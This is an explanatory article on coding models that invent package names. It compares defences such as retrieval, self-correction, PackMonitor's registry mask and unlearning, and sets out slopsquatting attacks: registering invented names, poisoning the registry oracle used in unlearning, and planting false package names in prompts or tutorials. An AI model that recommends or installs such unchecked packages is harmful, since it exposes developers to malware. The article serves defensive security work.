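Retrieval adds descriptions of real packages to the prompt. In the PackMonitor team's tests of five models, it cut DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented packages from 8.39% to 5.77% but made little difference to the other four. Qwen2.5-Coder's rate rose slightly, from 3.25% to 3.33%.

Djire and colleagues found larger but uneven effects. They report in their abstract that retrieval lowered the rate in 18 of 32 combinations of model and language, but their detailed results show a fall in 24. Most of the failures were in JavaScript, where retrieval raised the rate for seven of the eight models. The average increase across all eight was 12.7 percentage points, and Gemma 3 1B's rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. The researchers suspect that the index of npm packages, or the way they searched it, caused the increase.

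Asking a model to check its own package names has also had mixed results. Spracklen and colleagues showed four models a mixture of real and invented names, and three told them apart more than 75% of the time. But CodeLlama classified most names as valid, which probably explains why self-correction lowered its rate of invented names only from 26.28% to 25.51% in the figures the PackMonitor paper cites.

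### What PackMonitor's zero covers

PackMonitor reduces the rate of invented package names to 0% because its mask blocks every name outside its list of 706,618 from PyPI. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, which added between 0.06 and 0.58 seconds. Most of the work is preparing the list, which the system does once in about four seconds. It can then load the result in less than a tenth of a second.

The zero applies only to names that follow `pip install` in a block of code. It doesn't cover import statements, files that list a project's requirements, or instructions for building a software container. This gap could be serious, because only 7% of the outputs in the baseline study, where the prompts didn't ask for install commands, contained one. In the other cases a developer has to work out what to install, perhaps by asking the model again, and PackMonitor helps only if the reply contains a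 command it monitors.

The listed name that replaces an invented one may be irrelevant to the task, as can happen with a mask built from real legal citations. The paper's hallucination measures are based only on whether a name is on the list, so they don't show how often the replacement was useful. The unchanged HumanEval scores don't show this either, because the mask doesn't change ordinary code.

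An ordinary lookup afterwards would reject the same names and leave a record of them, but the system would then need a second attempt.

### When someone registers the name

A registry check shows that a name exists, not that the package is safe. This matters more for security than the 0% does. If nobody has registered an invented name, installing it fails with or without a check. Once an attacker registers the name, it passes a check against the live registry. The check therefore saves developers from failed installations but does almost nothing against slopsquatting.

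Unlearning's training loop also relies on the registry to tell real names from invented ones. If an attacker registers an invented name before the developers save their copy of PyPI, training treats the name as real and reinforces it, so the model recommends the malware more often than before. This is oracle poisoning, and *LLM Ghostbusters* warns that the failure is silent, because nothing in the loop distinguishes an attacker's registration from an honest one. Retrieval has a similar weakness, since an index built from the live registry would include the attacker's description of the package.

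The models in Churilov's study invented 2,282 package names, and within about six months people had registered 25 of them, or 1.1%. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, two others were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22. Some of those may be harmless, because researchers and defenders also reserve names.

If 4% of a model's package mentions are invented and 1% of invented names get registered, about one mention in 2,500 leads to a package that someone registered afterwards. That assumes people register common and rare invented names equally often. An attacker would choose the common ones, so the share could be higher.

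Churilov's list of names that all five models invented became public by mistake on 30 April 2026 and stayed up until November. Publication had no visible effect on registrations. People registered 1 of the 104 names on the list and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in both cases. This is only mildly reassuring because the groups were small. The study could reliably have detected a rise from 1% to about 10%, but not a doubling.

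At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries later removed. npm now keeps a harmless placeholder under 13 of these names, so an existence check would approve them and a developer would install an empty package. The other ten were on PyPI and no longer exist there.

### What a better oracle needs

A safer check must test more than whether a package name is registered today, but each stricter rule also rejects some legitimate packages, at least for a while.

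| A name passes if it is | What still gets through | What happens to a new, honest package |
|---|---|---|
| on the registry now | any malware not yet removed | passes at once |
| on a saved copy of the registry | malware older than the copy | fails until someone updates the copy |
| at least 90 days old | malware that went unnoticed for 90 days | fails for 90 days |
| on a curated list | malware that the reviewers missed | fails until someone reviews it |

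A saved copy of the package list protects against later registrations because it doesn't include them. PackMonitor's list works this way between updates, although its designers recommend updating it regularly. Each update also adds any packages attackers have registered since the last one. Without updates, the list soon falls behind PyPI, which had about 857,000 names by July 2026. A system still using the 706,618 names would reject more than one package in six.

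BOUND used a more precise rule, counting a package as real only if it had a release before the model's training cutoff. This rule wrongly rejects very little from a model that answers from memory, because the model can't have learned about packages released later. If it names one anyway, either the match is a coincidence or someone registered the name as a trap. The rule suits a coding agent with web search less well, since the agent or the user may have found a new package legitimately. It also accepts malware released before the cutoff. Different models invent some of the same package names, so an attacker could register a name that today's models invent, and the rule would accept it for models with a later cutoff.

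A minimum package age can be enforced without knowing the model's training cutoff. It gives the registry and security companies time to find malware before an agent installs it. An attacker can register a name and wait, but must keep the package from looking suspicious the whole time.

Curated lists apply default denial to packages. They offer the strongest protection of the four if the reviewers are careful, but they also take the most work. Spracklen and colleagues found that the models that invented packages least often also drew on a smaller set of packages, so a list of popular ones might cover most of what a good model recommends. Specialised work would still need some packages that are not on the list.

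The lookup needs care whatever the rule. Churilov queried each registry in two independent ways, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as missing only if all the answers agreed. Churilov treated timeouts and server errors as unknown, compared each package's creation date with the time when the model named it, and searched a public database of known malicious packages. A security team could use the same records in a live check. Checking the malware database doesn't delay legitimate packages, but it can't catch an attack that nobody has reported yet.

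Registries can protect everyone at once by refusing to register names that models often invent. PyPI already prohibits some names. But someone has to find the invented names before attackers do, and repeat the search whenever a new model comes out.

### False names in the prompt

In all these tests, the false name came from the model. It can also come from the user, who might have copied it from a bad tutorial. Djire and colleagues tested this with prompts that told the models to install and use packages that don't exist. They collected 1,000 false names each for Python and JavaScript, and reused them for Ruby and Rust.

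With ordinary decoding, 46.6% to 92.5% of the packages that the models named in response to the seeded prompts did not exist. Doing well on ordinary prompts gave little protection. Mistral-7B had the lowest overall rate of invented packages on ordinary prompts, at 16.1%, but its rates on the seeded prompts ranged from 46.6% in Rust to 76.6% in Ruby. The models were partly following instructions, which most of their training rewards.

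Retrieval gave the lowest rate in 16 of the 32 combinations of model and language, and self-correction in 13. The best result was for Gemma 3 4B in Python, where retrieval cut the rate from 77.2% to 11.4%. But in Rust, retrieval raised the rate for six of the eight models. Self-correction worked best for the more capable models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, whose rate in Python fell from 71.4% to 32.5%. Methods that only change how the model picks its tokens were unreliable. They use no outside source, and the false name in the prompt makes the same name more likely in the answer.

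Looking up each package in the registry before installation would have caught the false Python and JavaScript names, however the prompt was worded, because the researchers had confirmed that none of them was registered. But a real attacker who plants a name in a tutorial would register it first. The lookup would then approve the package, and the defence would depend on the package's age, a malware record or a curated list.

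### The case for changing the weights

*LLM Ghostbusters* argues that checks at the time of use are not enough. Filtering leaves the model's underlying error rate unchanged, needs access to a registry, and delays every answer. If the filter rejects a name, the model may invent another when it tries again. Unlearning removes much of the fault from the weights, so it helps even where nobody runs a check.

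The point about delay is weak for this fault, because PackMonitor adds about half a second at most and needs only a saved list. The point about missing checks is much stronger. People copy code from a chat window into their own terminal, and anyone can download an open model and run it with no safeguards. The company that trained the model can't make these users check package names, but it can give them a model that invents fewer of them.

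A check against the live registry misses invented names that someone has registered, but training also makes the model less likely to write those names. For the smaller model, if 1% of invented names are registered, training reduces the share of package mentions that are invented but pass the check from about 0.21% to 0.026%. This assumes that the invented names that remain after training are no more likely to be registered than those before it.

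An attacker can undermine that assumption by sampling the retrained model and registering the names it still invents. This is cheap, since Churilov's whole study of five models cost about $1,160 in fees to AI companies. Retraining against the new names takes another round of unlearning, and somebody must first check its copy of the registry for the attacker's packages. In the meantime, a minimum package age or a curated list would keep those packages out without anyone having to know their names.
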